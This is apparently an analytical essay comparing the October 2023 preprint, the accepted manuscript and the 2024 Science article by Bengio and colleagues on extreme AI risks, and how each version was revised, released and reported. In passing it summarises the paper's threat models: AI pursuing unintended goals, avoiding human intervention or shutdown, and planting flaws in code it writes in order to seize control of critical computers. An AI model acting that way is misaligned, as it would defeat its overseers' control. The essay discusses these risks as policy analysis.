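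This stability is not surprising, because any change to a central demand would have needed the agreement of two dozen people with different reasons for signing. Pieter Abbeel, for example, had not signed the earlier open letters on AI risk, and told TIME that he joined this paper because its cautiously optimistic tone was closer to his own view. Some authors might have withdrawn if the extinction warning had been dropped or made more prominent. It was much easier to agree on better evidence for claims that everyone had already accepted.

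The framing did change. In the October abstract, the authors "propose urgent priorities". The abstract of the accepted manuscript is about three times as long and offers a "comprehensive plan". It also gives a reason for the paper, "a lack of consensus about how exactly such risks arise", which the account of the two causes is meant to address. The title now refers to "extreme" risks, a narrower subject than the "societal-scale" risks of the October version.

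### How much was due to peer review?

Not every improvement between the October version and the *Science* article can be credited to the referees. The research problem on bias, the power to halt deployment and the burden of proof on companies, all of which are in the published article, were already in the November version, which was on arXiv before a round of review was likely to have finished.

The proposal for safety cases could have come from the authors themselves. It looks like something a referee might suggest, because safety cases have a long history in other industries and most computer scientists would not have come across them. But the authors had accepted the basic principle by 12 November, and one of them, Krueger, was an expert on the subject. In March 2024, he and three colleagues outside the group published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. *Black-Box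 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which he co-wrote in January, makes the case for the kind of access that the accepted manuscript demands, so that proposal could also have come through him rather than a referee.

Events also explain changes other than the mention of the White House's executive order. The European Union, for example, agreed on its AI Act after the October release. By spring 2024 the authors could hardly have repeated that no comparable frameworks existed without mentioning these developments. A referee may well have complained about the sentence, but the authors would probably have had to change it anyway.

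The journal's format may explain some of the extra length. The main text of the October version has roughly 1,700 words, well under the Policy Forum's limit, so the authors had room to explain the proposals more fully before any referee had seen them.

Review is a better explanation for the remaining changes. The growth rates, the two causes of unintended goals, the limits of testing and the extra sentence on liability answer questions that a critical reader would ask. Such a reader would want to know how fast progress is, how exactly this would go wrong, whether testing could detect it, and what happens if a company says it could not have known. No event of those months made these additions necessary, and the authors already had the literature on the two causes in October.

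The web pages that the authors consulted on 12 February 2024, when they were probably responding to referees, also provide some support. The Chinese rules and the British paper on regulation fit the new passage on what governments had done, and the defence ministry's guidance fits the comparison with industries that already use safety cases. A referee who asked for precedents, or who said that their paper left out existing policy, would have sent the authors to these sources.

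Still, this evidence is circumstantial, because an editor or a co-author rereading the draft after three months could have asked for the same changes. Peer review most plausibly led the authors to add evidence and explanation, and perhaps to be more careful about what they didn't know. There is little sign that it changed what they wanted governments and companies to do. The manuscript they first submitted would be a better test than any of the public versions. If it already contained the growth rates and the two causes, the referees could be credited with very little.

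### How much preprints usually change

Large-scale comparisons suggest that most papers change less than this one did. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) measured the similarity between arXiv papers and their later journal versions in five ways and found very little difference. Since the newest arXiv version might already include changes made for the journal, the researchers repeated the comparison with the first version of each paper. The similarity scores were somewhat lower, but the conclusion was the same. An earlier edition, *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (2016), also reported lower scores for first versions.

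The second comparison is the relevant one for Bengio and colleagues' paper. Most authors in the study had uploaded their newest arXiv version before the journal published the article, but Bengio and colleagues posted theirs, the accepted manuscript, only after publication. Comparing that version with the printed article would leave out everything that changed between October and the end of the review. The paper has three arXiv versions, which is a little unusual. In the study's sample, 58% of papers had more than one version, but only 13% had exactly three.

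It is hard to tell who caused a change, because authors also revise papers on their own initiative. In the 2018 study, the researchers reasoned that publishers might be responsible for more of the changes if the first versions differed much more from the published articles than the last versions did. In this case, a comparison that started from the October version would attribute the November changes to the journal.

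*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) is a closer parallel. It examines referees' comments and the differences between preprints and published papers. As its full title indicates, review had a limited effect on content. Of the papers studied, 80.0% were longer when published, though many sections changed in length by less than 10%. Discussion sections grew most often, in 89.4% of cases, while 26.3% of results sections and 30.0% of introductions became shorter.

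The pattern makes sense because a results section depends on what the researchers found, and a referee can't ask for different results. In the discussion, authors interpret their findings and answer objections, so there is nearly always something to add. A policy article has no results section and is almost all discussion, so it is less surprising that Bengio and colleagues added so much. Comparisons based mainly on research papers probably understate how much an article like theirs normally changes.

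## What changed between the accepted manuscript and the printed article

The printed article is about a tenth shorter than the accepted manuscript, and nearly all the cuts are in the account of what could go wrong. The research problems and policy proposals are almost unchanged. Most of the manuscript's 95 references are also left out of the printed version, because the journal allows only 15 in print.

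Either the editors or the authors may have shortened the manuscript. The co-author who explained Kahneman's approval mentioned "editorial comments", which suggests that the editors asked for changes and the corresponding authors made at least some of them. The editors could also have cut the text themselves and sent it back for checking. The Policy Forum's 3,000-word limit does not fully explain the cuts, since the manuscript was already under it, at about 2,800 words without the abstract. The article fills four journal pages, which may have been the tighter constraint.

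The cuts probably came late. The manuscript's first reference is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from 2023, a web page that Bengio and colleagues last checked on 1 May 2024. If they were still working on the long text that day, someone shortened it within the 19 days before publication. But they may have kept tidying the long version after the editors had a shorter one. A commenter under JanB's post did not remember another round of approval for the final edits, so some of the 25 authors may have first seen the shorter account of the risks in *Science*.

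### Title, subtitle and opening

The new title includes the word "extreme". The third arXiv version has the same title, but the authors posted it two days after the article came out and may have copied the journal's wording, so we can't tell from it who proposed the change. Bengio had co-written a paper called *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023, so the authors did not need an editor to suggest the word. But the manuscript still has a section called "Societal-scale risks", the term the authors used in October, so they may have settled their headings before anyone changed the title.

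Biased hiring software is a societal-scale risk, but few people would call it extreme. The new title leads readers to expect an article about catastrophes, and the printed text fits that expectation better than the manuscript.

*Science* also added a subtitle that the preprint did not have: "preparation requires technical research and development, as well as adaptive, proactive governance". Oxford's repository record for the article uses this subtitle in place of an abstract, so readers of the record see how to prepare for extreme risks but no description of the risks themselves.

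The abstract lost 20 words, almost all of them from two places. The printed version omits a sentence that began "In this short consensus paper" and introduced a description of the risks. The word "consensus" occurs only once in the printed English text, where the authors write that there is "a lack of consensus about how to manage" extreme risks. Russell still called the article a consensus paper in the University of Oxford's announcement on the day of publication, so the authors had not stopped thinking of it as one. An editor may have found it confusing to read in the same paragraph that consensus was lacking and that this was a consensus paper.

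The other deletion changes a claim. In the manuscript, the authors said there was no consensus about "how exactly such risks arise" or how to manage them. In print, only the disagreement about management is left. A reader could wrongly conclude that experts in 2024 largely agreed on how AI might cause a catastrophe, which the authors had not claimed. The deletion does match the rest of the printed article, which has much less on how the risks arise.

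These sentences are probably more prominent in print than most abstracts. They include a reference number, which is rare in an abstract, so *Science* may have used the paragraph to open the article.

### Where the cuts fell

A word count that leaves out citation marks gives these lengths:

| Part of the text | Accepted manuscript | Printed article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 169 | 149 | −20 |
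| Progress in AI and the need to prepare | 439 | 427 | −12 |
| Account of the risks | 613 | 336 | −277 |
| Technical research | 730 | 738 | +8 |
| Governance | 1,033 | 1,045 | +12 |
| Total | 2,984 | 2,695 | −289 |

The account of the risks lost 277 words, or 45%, while the sections on research and governance grew slightly. An even cut across the main text would have taken about 60 words from it. The manuscript had 1.7 words about governance for every word about the risks, and the printed article had 3.1. The printed article combines progress and risks in a single section, "Rapid progress, high stakes", so where to divide them is a matter of judgement, but moving the line by a sentence or two would not change the result.

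The order of the merged section also changed. The manuscript, like the October version, said the world was not on track before it described the dangers. The printed article describes the dangers first, which is easier to follow.

Three of the deleted passages connected future dangers to something already happening. One was the example of GPT-4, which developers had quickly adapted to browse the web and use other software. The printed article still defines autonomous AI as systems that can use tools such as computers to act in the world, but it no longer gives an example.

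The printed article also leaves out a passage about software. The accepted manuscript said that AI assistants were already helping to write a substantial share of the world's computer code, and that a future system could insert security flaws into that code and later exploit them to take control of the computers behind banks, armies or governments. The printed article still says that AI is getting better at hacking and that computer worms have long avoided detection. An organisation can try to keep out attacks like these, which come from outside, but it is harder to defend against a flaw in software that it asked the AI to write.

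In the third passage, the authors replied to critics who thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms by insisting that this was "not a question of either/or". Brauner evidently cared about this point, because he had co-written a TIME article on the same theme in August 2023, which the manuscript cited. He was also one of the two people most likely to be dealing with the editors, so the passage is unlikely to have been cut because the authors had changed their minds.

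The printed article still mentions social injustice and "the amplification of ongoing harms", and still calls for research on bias, but it no longer explains why someone worried about discrimination should support its programme. That explanation was one of the few places where the authors had responded to a different view. Its omission is a little surprising because the guidance to authors for this section of *Science*, as Ruhl and colleagues quoted it, was that "other views should be acknowledged".

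The three passages total 136 words in their November wording, about half of what the account of the risks lost. Without them, the account relies more on prediction. A sceptic in 2024 could have tried a version of GPT-4 that browsed the web, but nobody could examine an AI system that acquires resources to avoid being switched off.

The printed article still includes the authors' most important addition since October, the two causes of unintended goals, which takes up only two sentences and 53 words. If the account of the risks had to be much shorter, it made sense to keep this explanation and drop the examples, although a general reader might have found the examples easier to remember.

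The sentence comparing AI with climate change was also cut. It had 17 words in the November version, more than enough to account for the passage on progress being 12 words shorter.

The authors now justify acting early by claiming that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". The earlier climate comparison supported a different point, that governments respond slowly even to a danger that scientists have identified, and so need to start well before it is obvious. The new claim is more direct, but the authors give no figures for either cost, and someone who thinks that early regulation would delay useful medicines might disagree. The climate comparison was also weak, because scientists had measured global warming for decades, whereas the worst AI risks were still forecasts.

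### From competition to efficiency

One edit changed the reason people might hand over control to AI, from competition to efficiency. The accepted manuscript, like the October version, warned that organisations that kept paying people to check AI's decisions would "risk being outcompeted". The printed article says instead that organisations may give autonomous AI important roles in society "in the name of efficiency".

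Suppose two insurance companies use AI to decide claims and pay staff to check the decisions. If one company stops checking, it can lower its prices, and the other must do the same or lose customers. Both managers may believe the checks are worth the money, yet both end up without them. This is a collective problem, because neither company can solve it by being careful.

A manager who drops the checks just to save money may be making a bad decision, but a more cautious manager could decide otherwise. The phrase "in the name of efficiency" suggests that efficiency might be an excuse.

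The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager who wants to save money might reconsider after reading about an accident at another company, or after a lawyer explains who would have to pay for one. But a manager who already wants to keep the checks, and can't afford to be the only one, would be helped only by something that binds both companies, such as a law requiring human checks. The competition argument therefore strongly supported binding rules, particularly the proposal that governments be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable AI "in key societal roles". The printed article keeps that proposal but gives a weaker explanation of why organisations would not restrict it themselves.

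The difference also matters to people who study how such a loss of control might unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks, and sets out the steps from the initial hazard to the final harm to help people look for places to intervene. Handing over one role after another is a form of gradual loss of control. Someone listing its steps from the manuscript would put pressure from competitors near the beginning, while someone who had only the printed sentence might leave it out.

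The printed article still discusses competition. The authors warn in the research section that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. They say in the governance section that companies, militaries and governments may "seek a competitive edge" by neglecting safety or by giving key roles to AI with too little oversight. A careful reader could reconstruct the original argument from these two passages.

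The authors said only in the deleted sentences that an organisation might give up human control because it had no good alternative. The developers in the research section face pressure, but they are building AI, not handing over roles to it. The organisations in the governance section do hand over roles, but they do it to get ahead.

There is little reason to think the authors had abandoned the idea. In the manuscript, they supported it with two papers from June 2023. Russell co-wrote one, and Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, another of the 25 authors, worked on the other. Most likely, someone replaced three sentences with one to save space, and "efficiency" seemed close enough.

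### The policy proposals

The wording of the proposals barely changed. The 42-word sentence on licensing and the other powers that governments need over exceptionally capable AI differs by only one comma between the November version and the printed article. The definition of if-then commitments also stayed the same, apart from quotation marks around "if-then".

An editor of a policy section might well prefer to keep the proposals and shorten the background. The authors may have wanted the same thing, since their account of the risks had been public since October and much of the detail in the proposals was new. The drawback is that they ask for equally strict measures but give readers fewer reasons to accept them, which matters mainly for readers who don't already worry about AI.

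The Chinese translation on Tsinghua University's website is looser in places. It uses a word that means "manage" where Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to "license" the development of the most capable systems, and it says only that regulators "can" require access for outside auditors, not that they "can and should". Both changes make the proposals milder. But the translators also turned AI's potential to "develop ideas autonomously" into "autonomous consciousness", which makes the technology sound more alarming. The differences are more likely to come from loose translation than from an attempt to soften the article, though a Chinese official who read only the translation could miss the call for licensing.

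### Checking a claim in the printed article

A reader who doubts a claim in the accepted manuscript can follow a number to the reference list at the end of the file. For example, the manuscript cites a 1989 article about the internet worm for the claim that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection. The printed article gives only "see SM" for this claim, so the reader has to open the supplementary materials, look for the part about worms, and then find the source.

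The early part of the article lost the most references. Reference 1 is in the opening paragraph, and reference 3 comes where the authors write that AI systems might try to avoid human intervention. Journals normally number references in order of first appearance, so at most one other source can have a number between those two points. That stretch includes the growth rates, the companies' cash reserves, the list of social harms and the two causes of unintended goals. In the manuscript, the authors had cited 33 other sources by the same point, though some were in passages that the printed article omits.

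The manuscript cites a separate source for each of the three growth rates, so at least two of them can't have a numbered reference in print. For the claim that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, it cites a 2022 paper called *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The title shows that the figure comes from software that analyses images, whereas the article applies it to AI in general. The figure may still be a reasonable estimate, but algorithms for language models could have improved faster or more slowly, and a reader of the printed page has no way of knowing about this uncertainty.

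Researchers have complained about this system for years. In *Use and mis-use of supplementary material in science publications*, Pop and Salzberg (2015) described a *Science* article in which one citation in the main text covered 71 pages of supplementary text. They accepted that supplements can make an article easier to read, but argued that strict limits on printed references harm scholarship, since adding references online costs almost nothing. In *Ten simple rules for making the supplement increase your paper's impact*, Grimm, Berger and Mammola (2026) recommend that every pointer lead to the exact subsection, ideally through a link, and "See SM" falls well short of that. The problem is less serious for a policy article than for the genetics paper Pop and Salzberg described, because a list of sources is easier to search than dozens of pages on methods.

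Researchers whose work is cited only in a supplement can miss out on citation credit too. *An increasing citation black hole in ecology and evolution* (Rafferty, Wong and Chapple, 2014) reported that citation-counting services did not include references found only in supplements. These made up 6% of all references in the four journals surveyed in 2012. If every manuscript reference left out of the printed article went into the supplement, the share for this article would be 80 out of 95, or 84%. The loss may be smaller, because *Science* has asked authors to add such references to the end of the main list, and a service that indexes arXiv could count them in the version posted there.

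The easiest way to check most claims is to read the accepted manuscript alongside the printed article. This is especially useful for readers who start with the Tsinghua copy, which has almost no reference marks. It works well for the sections on research and governance, where the wording is nearly the same. It doesn't work for the sentence about efficiency, because the authors cited the two papers at that point in the manuscript to support the argument about competition.

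## How the Science article was released and reported

*Science* put the article online, free to read, on Monday 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Monday was not the usual day, as embargoes on the journal's papers usually lift on Thursdays, according to *What is research journal embargo?*, a guide for new science writers (Cutts, 2026). An embargo lets reporters see a paper early if they agree to publish nothing about it before a set time.

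### Three days early

*Science* dates its issues on Fridays and puts the contents online the day before. Its regular highlights column, *In Science Journals*, kept to this schedule that spring, with instalments going online on Thursdays 21 March (Walia, Szuromi and colleagues, 2024), 9 May (Maroso, Smith and colleagues, 2024) and 30 May (Smith, Lavine and colleagues, 2024). The Policy Forum section seems to follow the same pattern. *No new fossil fuel projects* (Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye, 2024) appeared in that section in the issue after the AI article, and also went online on Thursday 30 May.

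The Hebrew University's record places the article by Bengio and colleagues in the issue of Friday 24 May, so it would normally have gone online on Thursday 23 May, the day after the summit ended. The journal published it three days early, the day before the summit began.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the article came out ahead of schedule. The journal's publisher, AAAS, did not mention Seoul in its press notice. The University of Oxford and the Vector Institute did, but neither pointed out that the article was early. The summit is still the obvious reason. The authors may have asked for an earlier date, or the editors may have chosen it themselves, since an article telling governments what to do about AI is more newsworthy before they meet than after.

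The embargo left reporters little time. AAAS runs EurekAlert!, a website that gives journalists early access to papers and press releases. EurekAlert! (2018) told press officers that the *Science* journals allowed embargoed outreach only from four days before publication. If that rule still applied in 2024, reporters could have heard about the article from Thursday 16 May, with a weekend before publication. The previous October, the authors were releasing the paper themselves, so they could brief whomever they liked. TIME quoted three of them on the day the paper came out, so its reporter had probably seen the text in advance.

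### Three descriptions of one article

AAAS's notice is on Scimex, a service for journalists in Australia and New Zealand, under the heading *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* AAAS called the article a Policy Forum and began with the "lack of consensus" about how to manage the risks, a phrase from the printed abstract by Bengio and colleagues. Scimex used slightly stronger wording in its own introduction, writing that there was "currently no consensus".

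AAAS also got the main spending demand wrong. According to the notice, the authors wanted technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third "of their budgets" into assessing and reducing risks, but they had asked for one-third of AI research and development budgets. For a company like Alphabet, which also spends money on search, advertising and offices, one-third of the whole budget would be far more, and a reporter who relied on the notice could have made the authors look unreasonable.

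The University of Oxford called the article "an expert consensus paper" and opened by complaining that governments had done too little since Bletchley Park. Its description is compatible with AAAS's, because AAAS was referring to researchers in general and Oxford to the 25 authors. But a reporter who received both might well have wondered which was right.

Oxford also claimed that this was the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. But 24 of the 25 had agreed on most of the same priorities in the preprint the previous October. The claim is true only if the preprint and the Science article count as one paper, and Oxford did not mention the preprint.

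To support the authors' call for better-funded oversight, Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was 670 times as large. The comparison is striking but not quite fair, because the FDA regulates food, medicines and medical devices for the whole country, while the institute was a few months old and had no power to approve or ban anything. The cost of training GPT-4 might have made the point better. It was more than $100 million, over ten times the annual budget of the institute that was supposed to help test models like it.

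Oxford was also stricter than the paper in one place. It wrote that companies should have to "demonstrate their systems cannot cause harm", a standard that no carmaker or drug company could meet for its products. Oxford gave safety cases as the way to do this, but a safety case only has to show that the risks are acceptable.

The one-third target appears in Oxford's release only near the end, in two quotations from Gillian Hadfield. The shorter version that the University of Oxford put on its website on 21 May leaves it out. That version also quotes Jan Brauner warning about risks that "may seem like science fiction", in words that the first release attributed to Jeff Clune. Most likely, either somebody had drafted quotations for several authors to choose from and the names got mixed up, or Oxford preferred to quote its own researcher.

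The Toronto-based Vector Institute opened its release, dated 21 May, with the five Vector researchers among the authors (Hinton, Clune, Hadfield, Sheila McIlraith and Tegan Maharaj) and Canada's "unparalleled" expertise in AI safety. Tsinghua University likewise named its own professors, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, when it introduced its translation of the Science article. Vector softened the spending demand to "a greater proportion" of budgets, without giving a number. It also mentioned the earlier paper, which it said had been on arXiv since "last November" and had attracted a lot of media attention. The month was slightly wrong, perhaps because Vector used the date of the second arXiv version.

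| | AAAS, on Scimex | University of Oxford, 20 May | Vector Institute, 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the article | Policy Forum | "Expert consensus paper" | "Consensus paper" |
| Seoul summit | Not mentioned | In the headline | In the opening lines |
| Spending on safety | One-third of "their budgets" | One-third of AI research budgets, in quotations only | "A greater proportion" of budgets |
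| October paper | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned, dated to November |
| Peer review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The news in October 2023

Reuters had the most widely copied story in October, which led with the demand that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research money on safety. The first version, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (Mukherjee, 2023), called the paper a letter and its authors "signatories". Reuters refiled the story the same day as *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (Mukherjee, 2023), with a note explaining that the researchers wrote a paper. Copies of the first version had already been published by then. For example, China Daily's Hong Kong site ran Reuters' *Top researchers* (2023) with "letter" still in the opening sentence, while the American trade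 magazine Insurance Journal (2023) carried the corrected text.

TIME also mistakenly called the paper an open letter, and later added a correction. Other outlets that described it as an open letter included the Canadian business site The Logic and two technology sites, in TNW's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) and BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*. The mistake was easy to make because AI experts had already signed two prominent public statements that year, and this was a third short text with a long list of famous names and no journal attached. Stuart Russell himself called it a "statement" when he explained to TIME how it differed from the open letters. He said governments had accepted that the risks were real and were now asking what to do.

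Some of the October reports also added information that was not in the paper. The Logic noted that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for spending as much on safety as on capabilities, or half the budget. The one-third target was therefore lower than the two best-known authors had wanted, and may have been a figure that all 24 could accept. Mukherjee included companies' complaints about compliance costs and legal liability. VentureBeat, a technology site that summarised the proposals in detail, mentioned that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not think the risks called for such urgent measures. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that the paper had a policy supplement.

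### The news in May 2024

The story that spread furthest in May came from PA, a British news agency. Landi (2024), in *World leaders need to ‘get serious’ about AI*, led with the lack of progress since Bletchley Park, as Oxford had. *The Independent* published it early on 21 May. The Star in Malaysia republished it as *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024), and Ghana News Agency as *World leaders must ‘get serious’ about AI, experts warn at summit*.

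Landi depended heavily on Oxford's release. He quoted two co-authors, Philip Torr and Russell, and both quotes appear in the release word for word. He also repeated its statement that the authors included "Nobel laureates", although Daniel Kahneman was the only one until Hinton won the physics prize later that year, in October. Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies was seven months old, as Reuters had used it the previous October.

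Landi described a "new expert consensus paper published in the journal Science" without mentioning that most of the argument had been public since October. Readers who remembered the Reuters story might have thought a second group of experts had reached the same conclusion, when nearly the same group had published a longer version of the same paper.

Landi usefully added that an international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley Park, had just come out in interim form. Its contributors found that experts disagreed about how likely extreme risks such as loss of control were. Landi did not mention that Bengio chaired that report as well. His article described this disagreement within a few paragraphs of reporting a consensus among experts.

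The other coverage in May was less detailed. The culture magazine Dazed quoted the abstract's sentence about a "lack of consensus", so some of its readers saw the journal's wording too. Research Professional News, whose readers include university administrators, ran a short item titled *Experts call for stronger global action ahead of second AI Safety Summit* (2024). CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, named *Science* and stressed how few resources went into making AI safe.

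At least seven outlets, counting Reuters as one, wrote their own stories in October, and at least four did in May. This count is bound to miss some, so it is only weak evidence that the preprint got more coverage than the article. But there is no sign that publication in *Science* brought a bigger response. By May 2024 the best-known authors had been giving similar warnings for a year, and reporters had other AI stories to write, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all announced new products in the days before the summit.

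Peer review made no visible difference to the main stories. In October, Reuters, TIME and VentureBeat did not mention that no journal had reviewed the paper, and in May Landi did not mention that one had. The journal's name was more useful to reporters because it made clear what kind of document they had, which had been the main source of confusion in October, and because it gave Landi a familiar authority to cite in his third paragraph. He did not mention that the article had appeared in a section where *Science* allows opinion.

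### Counting citations

The article by Bengio and colleagues had 232 Scopus citations on 31 May 2026, two years and 11 days after publication, according to the Hebrew University's record. That is between nine and ten a month. The full number is probably higher, because Scopus mainly counts citations from journals, books and conference proceedings, and a lot of AI safety research appears only on arXiv.

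There is no comparable figure for the preprint, and one would be hard to produce now because all three arXiv versions share one entry under the *Science* title. Other databases have combined details of the two papers. On AMiner, a Chinese academic database, the web address of the page for the *Science* article still contains the October title. A Malaysian university library lists a 2023 internet publication under the 2024 article's title and with all 25 of its authors, including Trevor Darrell, who had not yet joined. A citation count on such a record could refer to either paper or both.

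Publication dates would help a little in separating citations of the preprint from citations of the *Science* article, since almost anything published before 20 May 2024 that cites the work must be citing the preprint. For later publications, a researcher could sort the citations by title, but this would also be unreliable, because someone who read only the arXiv version could have copied the new title from the arXiv entry.

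If someone separated the preprint's citations from the article's, and found that the preprint had 50 in its first seven months and the article had 80 in its own first seven, publication in Science might explain the extra 30, but so might other things. More people were writing about AI safety by late 2024, so more papers could cite the article. The article was also longer and contained more to cite, such as the proposal for safety cases, and thousands of people already knew its argument from the October 2023 preprint. Both papers listed Bengio and Hinton first, and they would have been widely cited wherever they published.

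A better test would compare the article with a similar paper, by equally famous people, that stayed on arXiv. Such a paper would be hard to find, and even then the journal's choice of what to publish would bias the comparison.

The news coverage has the same problem, because both papers came out just before a summit and reporters used the summit as the reason for the story each time. If *Science* had published on its usual Thursday, the article would have had to attract attention on its own, and the coverage would have better shown how much attention the journal's name added.

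## What a general-science journal offers a policy argument

None of the authors seems to have said publicly why they took the paper to *Science*. On LessWrong in October 2023, a co-author gave three reasons for working on it: it brought together leading academics from the West and China with nobody from industry, it was the first detailed explanation of society-wide risks by a group of highly credible experts, and it was the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from pausing AI. All three already applied once the text was on the authors' own website, so they don't explain why the authors spent another seven months getting it into a journal.

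The Alignment Forum post announcing the article by Bengio and colleagues gives the abstract, the authors and a link, but no reason for choosing *Science*, so any account of the motive is an inference. The co-author's reasons are mostly about who was speaking and who ought to act. People who think about a paper this way would probably want to publish it somewhere officials respect.

### Credibility with officials

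Akash, who posted long extracts in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, praised the "very respectable cast of authors" and expected it to affect how policymakers read the piece. But the preprint had almost the same authors, so his point is about them rather than the journal.

*Science* could add a different kind of credibility. An official who puts a paper in a minister's briefing may have to defend it to colleagues who have never heard of Bengio, and that is easier if the paper appeared in *Science* than if it was only on a website. Daniel Roy, the Vector Institute's research director, seems to have had something like this in mind when he said in the institute's release that "this scholarship" would give leaders in Seoul "a firm foundation for productive conversations". He was expressing a hope, which doesn't show that any delegate read the article.

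Experiments suggest that the journal's name makes an argument more credible only to some readers. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five studies in Germany and the United States on how non-scientists judge research findings. Participants found preprints as credible as journal articles when they were given no explanation of what a preprint is, but less credible after they read a short explanation of peer review. So a science adviser might give the *Science* article more weight than the October version, while a minister who had never thought about peer review might not. The findings were in psychology, though, and people may respond differently to a proposal to license AI development.

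In *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2021) found that policy documents about COVID-19 drew substantially on recent, peer-reviewed and highly cited research. International bodies such as the World Health Organization did most of the citing, and national governments largely got their science through them. The link between journal publication and policy citation is only a correlation, since officials may cite journal articles because the best work ends up in journals. In a pandemic, they also had thousands of new medical papers to choose from.

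If AI policy works in the same way, an international report is a better way to reach national governments than a journal article. Bengio was already chairing one, the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park.

The Seoul summit is weak evidence for the value of the journal. On its opening day, 16 AI companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model approached those levels. This resembles the if-then commitments in the paper, but companies and governments must have negotiated the text before the *Science* article came out the previous day. If the paper influenced the text, it was probably through the October version or through authors who spoke to officials directly. The idea was also older than the paper, as Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023.

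Credibility with officials still seems the most likely motive for publishing in *Science*, because the authors wanted governments to act and could expect a famous journal to help. It is much less clear whether publication there did help.

### Readers outside computer science

Bengio and colleagues filed the paper on arXiv under Computers and Society, a computer science category. Hardly any biologists or doctors check that category for new papers, but many of them see *Science*. Oxford's repository record for the article includes a PubMed number, so it is also listed in the main database of biomedical research. Someone who works on pandemic preparedness could come across it there, and the authors had good reason to want such readers because they were asking for defences against AI-assisted biological threats.

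The paper's authors may also have wanted readers in China. One commenter on the October text on LessWrong hoped that hearing from leading researchers would prompt the Chinese government to consult its own experts about AI risk. Chinese officials are unlikely to read LessWrong, but a Chinese university has reason to publicize a *Science* article, and Tsinghua translated this one. However, three of the authors were Tsinghua professors, so the university might have promoted the paper even as a preprint.

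Ruhl and colleagues found that lawyers rarely cite Policy Forum articles, so the benefit probably doesn't extend far into law. An author who mainly wanted to persuade legal scholars would do better with a law review.

### News, a lasting record and academic credit

News attention is a weaker explanation. The authors already knew they could get coverage in Reuters and TIME without a journal. The *Science* article seems to have received no more coverage than the preprint, though the authors could not have known that in advance and may well have hoped for more.

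The paper also had a permanent record before *Science* published it. The October website told readers how to cite it, with a gap for the arXiv number, which arXiv supplied two days later. ArXiv treats every paper it announces as part of the permanent scholarly record and removes one only for legal reasons. *Science* added a single fixed text. A citation to volume 384, pages 842 to 845, points to one wording, while the general arXiv link has led to three different ones.

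Academic credit probably mattered to some of the authors. The Hebrew University's record lists the article as a peer-reviewed journal contribution, which hiring and promotion committees look for. Hinton and Yao, who already had Turing Awards, had little to gain from another publication. Brauner and Mindermann were much earlier in their careers, and as the two corresponding authors they probably had the most say in where to submit the paper.

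Journal publication brings less credit in AI than in most sciences. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quoted a commentator who said that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". The October reference list on the website is consistent with this. Bengio and colleagues listed 22 of its 58 sources (38%) as arXiv papers, so they were willing to rely on work they had not seen in a journal. Authors from law or public policy, where arXiv is less familiar, probably had more use for an article in *Science*.

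The last possible benefit is a better text. ArXiv's moderators don't give authors feedback, so a journal was the more reliable way to get comments from strangers. The accepted manuscript was much better argued than the October version, probably in part because of peer review. But the authors could also have sent the draft to a few critics and posted a revision within weeks. The prospect of useful comments may have made the journal more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for choosing it.

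### What the journal cost

The article came out 209 days after the October version. By the authors' figures, the effective computing power behind the largest training runs was growing by a factor of about 10.5 a year, so it would have grown almost fourfold over those 209 days.

The delay did little harm to the central argument, which had been public since October, but it mattered more for the newer proposals. When European negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, the public could read the November version but not the full proposal for safety cases. The negotiators therefore could not have used that proposal, though there is no evidence that they would have.

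Limited space was less of a drawback than it seems. The printed article lost several good examples that were in the accepted manuscript, but its main text is still about 50% longer than the October version's.

They also gave up some freedom to share the text. Bengio and colleagues posted the accepted manuscript on arXiv with a note that it was there "for personal use, not for redistribution". Anyone can send a colleague the link, but a charity that wanted to reprint the article in a handbook would need the publisher's permission. The October text had circulated more freely, with complete copies on LessWrong and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the May announcement on the Alignment Forum contained only the abstract. This may be because of the restriction, or because the authors thought a link was enough, since *Science* had made the article free to read.

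Waiting for a journal was a fairly small disadvantage for authors this well known because they had published the preprint first. A group that kept its argument private until a journal accepted it would have missed the Bletchley Park summit.

### Other articles on AI policy in Science

Some of the 25 authors had followed the same route before. In April 2020, nearly 60 people, including Bengio, Hadfield, Maharaj and Krueger, posted a long report on arXiv called *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They proposed ten ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their systems, such as independent audits, rewards for finding safety flaws, and a shared record of incidents.

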